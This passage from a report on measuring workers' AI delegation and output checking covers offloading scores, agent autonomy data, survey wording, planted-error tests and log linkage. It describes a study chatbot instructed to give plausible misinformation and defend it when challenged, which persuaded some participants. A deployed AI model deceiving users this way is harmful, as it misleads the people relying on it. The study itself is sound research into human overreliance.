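Estimates for individual users are also imprecise. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to a random sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions. If half of an analyst's sessions are automation, a sample of 20 gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, which is too wide to compare two people. In the survey, people with a larger share of automated sessions were about as likely as others to say that they learned more with AI. But these are self-reports, and the automation category doesn't separate dependent offloading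 from autonomous offloading.

### Counting the steps that AI saved

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure delegation by comparing the work a person did with the work the same task would have taken without AI:

Offloading Score = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*

Here *n* is the number of steps the person took with AI, and *m* is the estimated number of steps without it. Suppose that an analyst deals with a claim in six steps:

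| Step with AI (invented) | Equivalent without AI | Steps without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open the claim file | The same | 1 |
| Have AI summarise the medical report | Read the report, list the injuries, write a summary | 3 |
| Decide the claim | The same | 1 |
| Have AI draft the letter | Find the standard wording, outline the letter, write it | 3 |
| Correct the letter | The same | 1 |
| Send it | The same | 1 |

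Without AI there would be ten steps, so the score is (10 − 6) ÷ 10 = 0.4. Sending the letter counts as much as reading a forty-page report, so this score doesn't mean that AI saved 40% of her time or effort. Checking also has little effect on the score. If she sent the letter without correcting it, *n* would be 5 and *m* would be 9, and the score would rise only to 0.44.

Padmakumar and colleagues record people's clicks, keystrokes and screens while they work to find the steps in each task. One language model describes the recording and groups it into steps. Another identifies the steps that involved AI and rewrites each as the steps an average person would have taken without AI, at the same level of detail as the surrounding work.

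These rewritten steps are the most uncertain part of the method. In one example, a developer accepted AI's changes to make a web page fit small screens, and the model replaced this with nine steps, including testing the page at several phone widths, running automated tests and writing a description of the change. A hurried developer might have skipped several of these steps, and a shorter imagined alternative would have lowered the score. The estimate also assumes an average person, so it will understate what AI saved a novice and overstate what it saved an expert who knows a shortcut.

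Padmakumar and colleagues tested the method by asking twenty participants to each rate five of the replacements for their own AI-assisted steps. Participants disagreed that the replacement was a reasonable alternative in 15% of cases. The simulated workflows also resembled recordings of people doing the same task more than recordings of other tasks, although this is a fairly weak test. Scores changed little when the researchers used a smaller model or reworded a fifth of the steps.

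They also replaced some of the AI-assisted steps with the simulated human ones. The average score fell by 6.9% when they replaced 5% of the AI-assisted steps and by 12.9% when they replaced 20%. A fall was almost certain because this change raises *n* and leaves *m* roughly unchanged, so an experiment was a more informative test.

### The experiment with 40 developers

The experiment varied time pressure, which earlier research had found makes people rely more on tools. Forty freelance developers each built one of four small web applications, such as a break timer or a recipe finder, with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four hours.

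| Measure | One hour | Four hours | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading Score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of final code from AI | 15.2% | 5.2% | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental load | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

A *p*-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the time limit had no effect. Only the Offloading Score differed significantly between the groups at the usual threshold of 0.05. Developers with one hour also more often reused the AI's output directly (in 25.6% of labelled interactions, against 11.9%) and rejected it less often.

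The result supports the score but doesn't show that it is better than the alternatives. The share of code from AI was almost three times as high in the one-hour group, and a somewhat larger study might well have found that difference significant too. A simpler measure from the same recordings, the share of steps that involved AI, did differ significantly between the groups (16.4% and 9.7%, *p* = 0.03). Mental load is also a weak comparison because it doesn't measure delegation. Developers separately estimated how they and the AI had shared the thinking, and those estimates had a correlation of only 0.23 with the Offloading Score.

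Developers in the one-hour group seem to have handed over bigger pieces of work at each step, which may explain the difference between the groups. Both groups averaged about the same number of AI-assisted steps, 17 and 18, but the scores imply that each of these steps replaced roughly eight human steps in the one-hour group and five in the four-hour group. This difference wouldn't show up in a count of interactions with AI. The estimates of eight and five depend on the simulated steps being right.

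A high Offloading Score doesn't by itself mean that someone overrelied on AI. Padmakumar and colleagues chose understanding as the goal and asked each developer ten questions about how their own application worked. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1 against the code. The researchers treated an average below 0.33, the grade for a "partially correct" answer, as too little understanding. They then looked for the Offloading Score above which developers tended to average below 0.33.

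Across all 40 developers, the correlation between the score and understanding was only −0.145, which could easily be chance. It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out a cluster of about 30% of the developers, who had delegated a moderate or large amount and still understood their code. Excluding people who don't fit a trend always makes the trend look stronger, so the resulting threshold needs testing on new people.

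Five of the excluded developers said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. One described in an interview how they had planned the work with AI through a long exchange. In four of the seven survey responses from people with high scores and poor understanding, respondents said they could have done the work themselves but used AI out of habit or to save time. The groups are tiny, but the difference between them resembles the one between autonomous and dependent offloading. If the insurer wants trainees to understand their decisions, it should test them on the claims they handled, because a limit on delegation alone would also penalise those who learn from AI.

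### Agents that work unattended

Delegation is moving from conversations to agents. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that agents produced 64% of the tokens (short pieces of text) that its business customers generated with ChatGPT and the agent Codex in June 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

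Neither figure is a measure of delegation depth. Agents generate a great deal of intermediate text, and their hours, like background minutes in a diary, depend on their speed. Counting messages is no better, as two invented analysts show:

| Invented figures | Analyst with a chatbot | Analyst with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One difficult letter | Comparing 40 policies with their claims |
| Messages from the analyst | 13 | 1 |
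| Minutes AI was in use | 25 | 12 |
| Time the task would take by hand | 30 minutes | 10 hours |

The first analyst is the heavier user by messages or minutes, but the second has handed over 20 times as much work. Recording attended and background time separately would show that the second analyst was doing something else for most of the 12 minutes, but it would not show the size of the job. The insurer should therefore ask workers roughly how long the job would have taken by hand. The answers should be in broad bands, because workers may not have done such a job manually for months.

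Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed public data on how people supervise agents. It covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026 and reports three measures that an employer could copy.

Run length is the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds. In autumn 2025, one run in a thousand was longer than about 25 minutes. By early January that cut-off had risen to more than 45 minutes, before declining somewhat. A typical user could therefore see no change while a few people handed over much longer jobs, so the insurer should report the longest runs as well as the median. Run length is still a poor guide to the amount of work, because using a faster model or splitting a job between several agents at once shortens it.

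Automatic approval means letting the agent act without asking permission for each action. New users left it on for the whole session in about 20% of their sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Claude Code asks for permission by default, so some of the increase may come from people learning to change the setting. A low rate of automatic approval doesn't guarantee close supervision, since an analyst can approve fifty requests without reading them.

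Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder jobs that need more correction. An interruption rate of zero could mean that the agent made no mistakes or that nobody was watching.

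The three measures are most useful when considered with the size and risk of the job. Anthropic also had Claude examine requests from customers' software and judge whether a person was involved in individual actions by agents. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. But a person may also review the finished work in another program that Anthropic can't observe.

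Expertise also complicates the interpretation. In a study of agent sessions, Anthropic found that Claude does more work per instruction for people who know more about the subject. Ma and colleagues found that experts more often broke the task into parts and steered the agent. The two findings are compatible if experts put more of the plan into each instruction. An hour of agent work can mean that the worker handed over only the execution, as with an expert's detailed plan, or the planning too, as with "sort out this claim". The insurer can tell these cases apart by reading a sample of instructions or by asking who decided how to do the task.

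### What each measure costs

The insurer expects about 1,690 answered prompts from moments when AI is in use. At seven seconds an answer, the four-level question would take a little over three hours of working time across all 150 analysts. The other measures cost more or answer narrower questions:

| Measure | Main cost (invented estimates) | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Four-level question | About 3 hours in total | Every prompt; averages for the workforce |
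| Three diary questions | 84 seconds a day for an analyst with four AI episodes | Finding which part of a task people hand over |
| Dependent and autonomous offloading statements | About a minute per analyst, once | Background on habits |
| Classification of conversations | Access to stored text; 20 hours for two people to label 200 conversations as a check | Trends within one approved tool |
| Offloading Score | 80 hours of screen recordings for 20 volunteers over one afternoon each | Close study of a few tasks |
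| Agent records | Little, if the employer's software already stores them | Permissions, interruptions and long runs |

Screen recordings would capture customers' medical details and analysts' private messages, so the Offloading Score is unsuitable for routine monitoring. It also misses phone calls and thinking away from the screen, which make up much of a claims analyst's work. The score may be most useful to the insurer as a check on the four-level rating question. Twenty volunteers could rate their tasks while the software records their screens, and the insurer could then see whether higher ratings go with higher scores. Comparing one average per volunteer would be a rough test, because a correlation of 0.5 among 20 people is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. The insurer would need to repeat the exercise before relying on the result.

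## Measuring whether the worker checked the output

In the six-step claim that illustrated the Offloading Score, sending the letter without correcting it raised the score only from 0.40 to 0.44, so checking needs its own measure. The insurer can ask analysts what they did with an output, look for traces of checking in software records, or plant a mistake and see whether anyone catches it.

### What counts as a check

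People use "checking" for acts of very different strength, so the insurer should define a check by what the analyst did.

| What the analyst did | Invented example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read it in full | Reads the whole letter before sending it | A wrong date that looks plausible |
| Compared it with a source | Looks up the date of the accident in the claim file | Anything she didn't look up |
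| Tested or ran it | Tries a new spreadsheet formula on three settled claims | Cases unlike those three |
| Recalculated | Adds up the repair invoices again | An invoice that belongs to another claim |
| Had a colleague review it | A senior analyst reads the refusal | Whatever the colleague skims |
| Had another AI review it | A second assistant reads the summary | Often, what the summary leaves out |

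Review by another AI is cheap, but its quality varies. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. The study did not count false alarms, so combining the systems' results may also have produced many unfounded objections. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both detection and false alarms for an AI checker of research papers. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and in a separate set of papers, human researchers confirmed 83% of the mistakes it flagged.

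An AI reviewer does much better when it has the source. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) gave a commercial model drafts containing errors and the source material, and it corrected every error in all 15 runs. The insurer should therefore record whether the analyst gave the second assistant the claim file or only the summary.

The insurer also has to decide which acts count as checking an output. Suppose that of 100 outputs, analysts discard 10, use 40 without reading them in full, only read another 20 in full before using them, and compare or test the remaining 30. The unchecked acceptance rate is 40% if reading counts as a check and 60% if it doesn't. Reading alone can reveal a rude sentence or a contradiction, but not a wrong policy limit. The insurer should publish both rates and say which acts each one counts as checks.

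### Wording the question

"Did you verify it?" encourages workers to answer yes, because conscientious employees verify things and the word is vague enough that an analyst who glanced at the first paragraph can say yes without feeling dishonest. The draft prompt's question, "Have you checked what it produced?", has the same weakness. "What did you do with it before using it?" works better because it doesn't suggest an answer and asks about actions. An analyst who wants to look careful then has to claim something specific, such as opening the policy, and she knows whether that is true.

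A revised item could read:

> **What did you do with this output before using it? Tick all that apply.**
>
> - Used it without reading all of it
> - Read all of it
> - Compared it with the claim file, the policy or another source
> - Recalculated a figure or tested it
> - Had a colleague look at it
> - Had an AI tool check it
> - Relied on a routine sample check or an automatic test
> - Haven't used it yet
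> - Decided not to use it

The option that people may be reluctant to admit comes first and is worded to sound as ordinary as the others. The list leaves out editing because people can edit an output without checking it. The item should refer to one identifiable output, such as "the letter you received at 10:42", because a question about what analysts usually do would reintroduce recall problems. If the analyst hasn't used the output yet, the next prompt should include the follow-up question.

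The longer list takes more time to answer, about 2 hours and 20 minutes across the whole study if it adds five seconds to each of the 1,690 prompts answered while AI is in use. The insurer can test whether the new wording is worth the extra time by giving each version to a random half of the analysts in a pilot. If 80% of one half say they verified an output but only 60% of the other half name anything they did, the vagueness of "verify" probably explains much of the difference.

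Researchers can also test whether workers have read what they claim to have read. Peh and colleagues are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI. After candidates submit their work, they lose access to the AI and answer short questions about what they submitted. An answer is correct if it matches the candidate's own document, even if the document is wrong. The insurer could occasionally ask the analyst what appeal deadline a letter gives. It should ask about a detail that the assistant supplied, because the analyst may have set the settlement figure herself and could know it without reading the letter.

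### What surveys report about unchecked use

None of the current surveys provides an unchecked acceptance rate. The closest figure comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's 47-country survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which reports that 66% had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. This combines 24% who had done so "rarely" with 42% who had done so at least sometimes. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports the 66% without this breakdown, which makes occasional lapses look habitual.

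In the same survey, 56% said they verify the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always. If the same employees answered both questions, at least 22% must be in both groups (66 + 56 − 100). The two answers are compatible, since someone can check nearly everything and still remember sending an email without reading it. Cited separately, the two figures could be used to support opposite conclusions about how careful workers are.

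Both questions fall short of the standards above. "Evaluating" and "verify" could mean anything from a glance to a recalculation, and "how often have you" sets no time period. The answers are also shares of people, which can't be converted into shares of outputs. The University of Melbourne and KPMG warn that although the survey was anonymous, it may understate complacent use because people want to look good. The same tendency would make the 56% too high.

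A newer American poll has similar problems. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026), 35% of more than 1,000 employed adults said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. In the headline, this becomes a third who "rarely check". The word "review" is also as vague as "verify". Resume Now, which commissioned the poll, sells an AI tool for writing CVs.

A survey of American engineers asked about specific ways of checking AI output. Allwork.Space (2026) reports that 52% do quick manual calculations and 29% consult textbooks or industry manuals. These answers are easier to interpret, and they show that the quicker check is more common. But they don't show how often engineers do either, so someone who has recalculated a single figure may count the same as someone who recalculates everything.

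Epoch AI's July poll on editing, which Ipsos ran, has a margin of error of only 3 percentage points for the full sample (Ipsos, 2026). A larger sample would therefore do little to improve it as a measure of checking, but asking a different question would help.

### Traces that checking leaves

Some checks leave traces in software, such as a record that someone opened a claim file or ran a test. These traces don't depend on the analyst's honesty, but each has several possible explanations.

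| Trace | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time before use | A very short time rules out a full reading | A long time may be a phone call |
| Copying and pasting | The analyst moved a whole passage at once | She may have read it first |
| Edits | She looked at the passage she changed | A correct output needs no edits |
| Opened sources | She had the file open after the output arrived | She may not have compared anything, or may have used a paper copy |
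| Tests run | Which tests ran, and whether they passed | The tests may not cover the fault |

Approval time is better evidence that a worker didn't check an output than that she did. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word letter takes 75 seconds to read. An analyst who sends it after eight seconds can't have read it all, but one who sends it after ten minutes may have been doing something else. Quick approval is reasonable if she watched the assistant write the letter or had already read an almost identical draft.

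For a claims office, the most useful trace is a record of which source documents the analyst opened, because analysts can find many serious errors only by comparing the output with the file. The record should name the relevant document and cover only the time after the output arrived. Otherwise, an analyst who had the medical report open all morning would seem to have checked every summary.

### An experiment with 77 participants

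Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of behaviour that go with accepting wrong answers. They presented the study, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, and paid them $25 each for about an hour and a half.

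Participants did three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to give plausible misinformation and defend it if challenged:

- In the ranking task, they put 15 items in order of importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot recommended a wrong order. Overreliance was how much worse participants did with the chatbot than without it.
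- In the summary task, they summarised a 700-word science article. The chatbot had 11 altered facts to work into its answers, and overreliance was the share of them that ended up in the participant's summary.
- In the travel task, they planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot had 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices, and the researchers scored the plans in the same way.

Each attempt had a 15-minute limit. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deletions, switches between windows and pauses of more than three seconds. Liu and colleagues cut these records into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. Of the 154 groups, 54 passed tests of consistency, and 18 of those came from people with distinctly high or low overreliance. The researchers read typical examples from these groups and described five patterns.

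| Pattern | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Travel | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without edits | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Reading the task first | Summary, travel | Did not appear | Scrolled through the task page early on |
| Returning to the chatbot's answer | Ranking | Went back for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds | Read the answer, then ranked the items alone |
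| Moving around the page | Summary | Scrolled quickly to an obvious spot, then copied or pasted a long passage | Clicked on exact places and made small changes |
| Hesitating and asking again | Ranking | Paused, questioned the chatbot and accepted its reply | Did not appear |

Only nine people showed the last pattern, but it matters for how the insurer defines a check. They noticed that something might be wrong, asked the chatbot about it, and accepted its justification. One wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with it and "it convinced me". Asking the same assistant whether it is sure, without giving it a source, should not count as a check, and time spent in conversation is poor evidence of scrutiny.

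The link between pasting and overreliance may partly result from how overreliance was scored. Liu and colleagues divided the number of false details in each travel plan by 20, the total the chatbot could have supplied, even if it gave that participant fewer. Someone who pasted in a long itinerary therefore had more chances to include false details than someone who wrote a short one, even if neither checked anything. The score also covers the whole task, so it doesn't show that the participant accepted a false detail during the stretch in which the pattern appeared.

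The sample and setting limit what these patterns show about workers. The participants were mostly young, had no particular expertise in moon survival or Copenhagen, and lost nothing if a museum price was wrong. The researchers chose tasks that would be hard to finish in 15 minutes without AI, so fast copying may have been a sensible way to meet the deadline. A claims analyst who has written hundreds of similar letters may know that only two lines need attention. She could paste a whole letter, check those two lines against the file and still look overreliant by these measures. She could also be more careless than the participants, because she does the task every day and isn't in an experiment.

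Errors were also unusually dense, with up to 11 in the summary of one short article. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. The insurer could use the patterns to choose which traces to record, but should not use them to label individual analysts.

### Testing with planted errors

Planting errors in the AI's output is the most direct test of checking, because researchers can see whether the worker catches each one. It also gives them a known number of errors to use as the denominator of the wrong-output acceptance rate. In ordinary work that number is unknown, because some errors go unnoticed.

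Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used planted errors in an experiment on office writing. They gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw an AI-generated plan and draft. Three of the plans contained one plausible fault (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. The other two plans were sound. Participants wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the fault. Accepting a faulty output counted as overreliance, and rejecting a sound one counted as underreliance.

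The experiment also tested whether questions about the plan make people more critical. One group had to identify an assumption behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth got no questions. The assumptions group had the lowest rate of overreliance and the what-if group the highest, and the difference between them was statistically significant. But neither differed significantly from the group that got no questions, so the result only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that the assumptions question reduces overreliance.

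A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found the opposite. The assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group without questions. The order of the four groups was exactly reversed, and so was the order of the tasks with and without errors. This may be because one of the analyses coded accurate answers as inaccurate. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the study is more useful for its scoring method than for its findings about the questions.

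Participants also knew that their job was to comment on the output, and good comments could earn them a bonus. The experiment therefore shows whether people can find an error when asked to look for one. To learn whether analysts check for errors without being asked, the insurer has to plant errors in their ordinary work.

#### Choosing the errors

The insurer should base the planted errors on real ones, such as those that analysts corrected or customers complained about over the past year, because absurd errors would make checking look better than it is. Analysts should be able to find every planted error from the claim file, since errors that no careful person could find would make checking look worse than it is. Some errors should be omissions, such as a summary that leaves out an earlier injury.

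Asking the assistant to make the mistake may not work. When Peh and colleagues told a model to state a falsehood about the material in front of it, it refused in all five attempts and sometimes explained why, which gave away the test. They now use separate code to insert the error after the model replies. They insert two kinds of error that are common in machine-written summaries, claims that the source doesn't support and omissions of relevant content.

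#### Protecting customers and debriefing analysts

No customer should receive a planted error. The safest method is to mix copies of closed claims into the normal queue, with the names and contact details changed, so that nothing an analyst does can affect a real person. However, analysts may recognise an old case or notice that the customer can't be phoned. Planting errors in live letters is more realistic, but the software must hold each letter, restore the correct text and release it only after someone has confirmed the correction. An analyst could still repeat the error on the phone, so the insurer should never use live claims to test payments, medical decisions or refusals.

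Before the study, the insurer should tell analysts that some outputs over the next few months may contain test errors. The warning may make them more careful, as questions about checking can, but a long period with few errors should weaken the effect. Soon after analysts have dealt with an output containing a planted error, they should learn what the error was and where in the file they could have found it. The outside team that holds the survey answers should also hold the test results, because one missed error shows very little about an analyst's usual work, and people who expect punishment will put their effort into spotting tests.

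#### What 40 errors can show

The invented insurer plants 40 errors, one each for 40 randomly chosen analysts, and 18 get through. The wrong-output acceptance rate is 18 ÷ 40 = 45%. With so few errors, the insurer should also report a confidence interval. The Wilson interval, which Epoch AI uses for its polls, works well for small samples:

interval = [ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

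With *p* = 0.45, *n* = 40 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 60%. The insurer can conclude that many errors of this kind get through, but not whether the share is a third or more than half. It would need around 95 planted errors to narrow the margin to about 10 percentage points either way. If the insurer trained its analysts and 12 of 40 new errors (30%) then got through, the 15-point improvement would be smaller than its 21-point margin of error.

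The interval covers only chance variation. The result also depends on which errors the insurer chose. Suppose that half of the 40 were wrong details, of which analysts missed 5, and half were omissions, of which they missed 13:

| Invented results | Planted | Missed | Share missed | Share of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong details | 20 | 5 | 25% | 80% |
| Omissions | 20 | 13 | 65% | 20% |
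| Total | 40 | 18 | 45% | 100% |

If 80% of the assistant's real errors are wrong details, the estimate for ordinary work is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 65% = 33%. This corrected figure is still uncertain because the insurer's error records may undercount omissions, which are harder to notice.

### Pairing errors with correct outputs

An analyst who rejected everything the assistant produced would catch all the planted errors. The insurer therefore needs to test correct outputs as well, including some that are surprising but true, such as an unusually high settlement that the policy does allow. Peh and colleagues recommend scoring the two together with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right from wrong from a general tendency to object:

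*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(share of errors caught) − Φ⁻¹(share of correct outputs rejected)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A score of 0 means people reject right and wrong outputs equally often. Because Φ⁻¹ is infinite at 0% and 100%, which are common results in small tests, the method adds half to each count and one to each total, so 22 errors caught out of 40 becomes 22.5 ÷ 41.

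Suppose the insurer also tests 40 correct outputs and compares itself with a more suspicious office:

| Invented results | The insurer | Suspicious office |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 40 | 22 | 36 |
| Correct outputs rejected or wrongly changed, of 40 | 4 | 28 |
| *d*′ | 1.35 | 0.72 |

The suspicious office catches far more errors, but it is worse at telling them from correct outputs. Its approach might still be right for a task where a missed error is a disaster and an unnecessary correction takes a minute. Peh and colleagues show that the best level of suspicion depends on both how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. That is a reason to keep planted errors rare in ordinary work. If half the outputs analysts received were wrong, they would soon become more suspicious than their real work requires.

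### Failed checks, samples and automatic tests

A record that someone checked an output doesn't show that the check worked. Suppose the insurer's analysts opened the claim file for 28 of the 40 outputs with planted errors and caught 22 of the errors, but accepted the other 12 outputs without opening the file. They then missed 18 errors, 12 because nobody checked and 6 despite a check. Reminding analysts to check might help with the 12, but catching the other 6 would take better checks, such as a list of the items to compare. Analysts caught 79% of the errors in the outputs they checked, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 90%. The insurer shouldn't use such figures to rank different kinds of check, because analysts may choose the more thorough ones for the hardest claims.

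Some workers have good reason to leave individual outputs unchecked, since checking can take more work than it saves. An analyst who has the assistant extract policy numbers from hundreds of forms may check a random ten. Measuring the share of outputs she checked would make her seem careless, although a sample can reveal a fault that affects many forms. But if 5% of the extractions are wrong, a sample of ten has only a 40% chance of including even one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and she would need to check 59 forms to raise that chance to 95%. The insurer should ask how many outputs the sample covered, how the analyst chose them and what she does when she finds an error.

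Automatic tests also count as checks, but only for the faults they can detect. A program that adds up the invoices will catch a wrong total but not a missing injury. The revised question therefore has a separate option for sample checks and automatic tests, so the insurer can report those outputs as a third group, separate from personally checked and unchecked outputs.

The insurer can also use planted errors to test its whole review process if it records where each one was caught. Suppose analysts let through 18 of the 40 errors, or 45%, and an automatic test then stopped 6 of those. Only 12 of the 40, or 30%, would have left the office. The 45% measures the analysts' reliance on the assistant, while the 30% measures the risk to customers. If the insurer reported only the lower figure, it could miss a decline in its analysts' checking until an error occurred that the automatic test wasn't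 built to catch.

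## Linking answers to software logs and correcting the estimates

The insurer can plant only a few dozen errors and send each analyst only five survey prompts a day, but its software can record every message analysts send to the official assistant. An outside team can compare that record with the analysts' answers, estimate how often the answers are wrong, and correct the results. The comparison is fair only if the log and the survey question cover the same AI use, and workplace logs omit much of employees' AI use.

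### What a log leaves out

| What the analyst does (invented) | What the official assistant's log shows |
|---|---|
| Asks ChatGPT about an exclusion on her own phone | Nothing |
| Reads a summary that the claims system generated by itself | Nothing, though the system's supplier may keep its own record |
| Drafts with one assistant while another compares policies | Half of what happened, unless someone combines two logs |
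| Spends twelve minutes reading a long answer | The moment the answer arrived |
| Pastes a draft into an email and rewrites it there | At most, that she copied the text |

Private use could be the largest gap. Of the 408 ChatGPT users studied in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 76.5% also used another chatbot more than once a month, and none of that use appeared in the ChatGPT histories they donated. The users were online study participants, so the share among claims analysts could be quite different.

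Even the log of a single product can be incomplete. GitHub's *Reconciling Copilot usage metrics across dashboards, APIs, and reports* explains that if developers switch off data collection in their code editor, the log lacks details of what they did with GitHub's coding assistant, although they may still count as active users. GitHub counts command-line use separately, and figures for a given day can take three days to become final. GitHub also calculates an acceptance rate, the number of code suggestions accepted divided by the number generated. This rate doesn't show how often developers accept suggestions without checking them, because a developer can study a suggestion before accepting it.

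People who never open the assistant leave no records, so Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, joins the log to a list of everyone who has access. Without such a list, the insurer could mistake the AI-in-use share among its users for the share across its whole workforce. Young leaves open how to combine data from several tools. The insurer can at least measure time across tools by aligning their logs by timestamp and counting each of the analyst's minutes once.

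### What logs showed in two Microsoft studies

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* reports a field experiment that Microsoft and 66 large firms ran between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms recruited 7,137 workers, and a random half got access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. The researchers followed most of them for six months. They could see when people read emails, attended meetings and edited documents, but not the contents.

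Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours. The estimated reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31%, for workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they were given access. This estimate attributes the whole effect to these regular users, so it is too high if occasional users saved time too. Dividing 1.3 by 3.6 implies that access turned about 36% of workers into regular users. Time in Teams meetings and in Word did not change significantly.

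The measured saving also depends on how the researchers converted clicks into hours. An email session begins when a worker opens a message and continues through any gap shorter than 15 minutes. Suppose an analyst opens four emails ten minutes apart and reads each for two minutes. This rule gives one session of 32 minutes, though she read for only eight. If she reads all four in a row, it gives eight minutes. Regular Copilot users grouped their email into fewer blocks, so part of the 3.6 hours may reflect this grouping instead of less reading. They also opened fewer emails, perhaps because they read Copilot's summaries, and a measure based on opening emails may miss some of the time spent on those summaries.

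The researchers could observe only Microsoft products, so they excluded from the meeting results ten firms that mainly used other software for video meetings. Workers in both groups could also use ChatGPT, so the experiment estimates the effect of adding Copilot to whatever AI people already had. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* discloses that three of its four authors worked for Microsoft, which reviewed the paper for privacy but left them full discretion over the results. The experiment is good evidence that access changed how people handled email. It is weaker evidence of how deeply they used Copilot, since anyone who used it once in a week counted as a user for that week.

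In *AI in the Enterprise*, a study of what people ask AI assistants for, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) used software to classify about 5.5 million Copilot Chat sessions, nearly all from June to September 2025. They estimate that 82% to 89% of use was for work. In a separate sample from one week in February 2026, almost 60% of requests were to look up information or refine existing text.

During the 2025 period, the share of requests for information fell from 38% to 33%, while the share for refining text rose from under 22% to 28.5%. Counts and colleagues suggest that people are moving from search towards working with the assistant on content. But these are shares of a changing total, so if the number of chats grew by more than 15% over the period, people asked for information more often than before. More refining doesn't necessarily mean deeper delegation either, since refining may only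 involve polishing a finished letter.

The data also exclude schools, customers whose data must stay in the EU, and Copilot features used inside a document or email. A worker who switches from pasting emails into the chat window to using Outlook's summary button would disappear from this log while using AI just as much. Programming requests also fell, and Counts and colleagues suspect they moved to specialised coding tools. Classifying the chats also adds some error, since chat-log measures tend to put too many chats into generic activities, as Bick and colleagues point out.

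### Recording what became of each output

Most logs stop at the assistant's reply. Young proposes recording what happened next, with one of five labels for each piece of work:

- The AI completed it and nobody reviewed it.
- A person reviewed and accepted it.
- A person overrode it with their own answer.
- The system passed it to a person, as designed.
- Somebody abandoned it partway.

If the labels were accurate, the insurer could calculate something close to an unchecked acceptance rate from all outputs instead of a sample. It would also need a sixth label for outputs that an analyst corrects and then uses, and a definition of "reviewed" that states which traces count as evidence of checking.

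The first label means different things for different systems. Suppose the insurer has one program that pays small windscreen claims automatically and another that drafts refusal letters for analysts to review. The windscreen program is meant to run without review, so a rise in overrides would be a reason to worry. But if a refusal letter is completed without review, someone has skipped a required step. If 70% of all work went through without review, the insurer couldn't tell from that figure whether automation was succeeding or supervision was failing, so it should report the two systems separately.

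Young is especially concerned about groups that review less over time, because they look excellent on ordinary measures. They complete a lot of work, override nothing and rarely need help. A fall in requests is also hard to interpret. Analysts may have stopped using an agent, or they may have scheduled it to start each morning.

Nobody has tested the five labels on real work. To recognise an override, software has to connect an analyst's later action, such as rewriting a letter in Word, with the earlier draft. Many systems don't record that connection. Young also found no published figures on how often people override AI agents. Clinicians override roughly 90% of automated alerts, but dismissing a pop-up warning is very different from rejecting finished work.

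### Joining logs to prompts and diaries

Workers report whether they were using AI at a given moment, such as 10:42, but a log records only when messages were sent, so someone has to decide how long use lasts after each message. Suppose a worker writes to the assistant at 10:00, 10:08 and 10:20. If messages up to 15 minutes apart belong to one session, she used AI for 20 minutes. With a ten-minute limit, her first session lasts eight minutes and the 10:20 message becomes a separate session of zero length. The outside team should watch a few volunteers work and set the limit before it sees the answers. It should also publish the results under a shorter and a longer limit.

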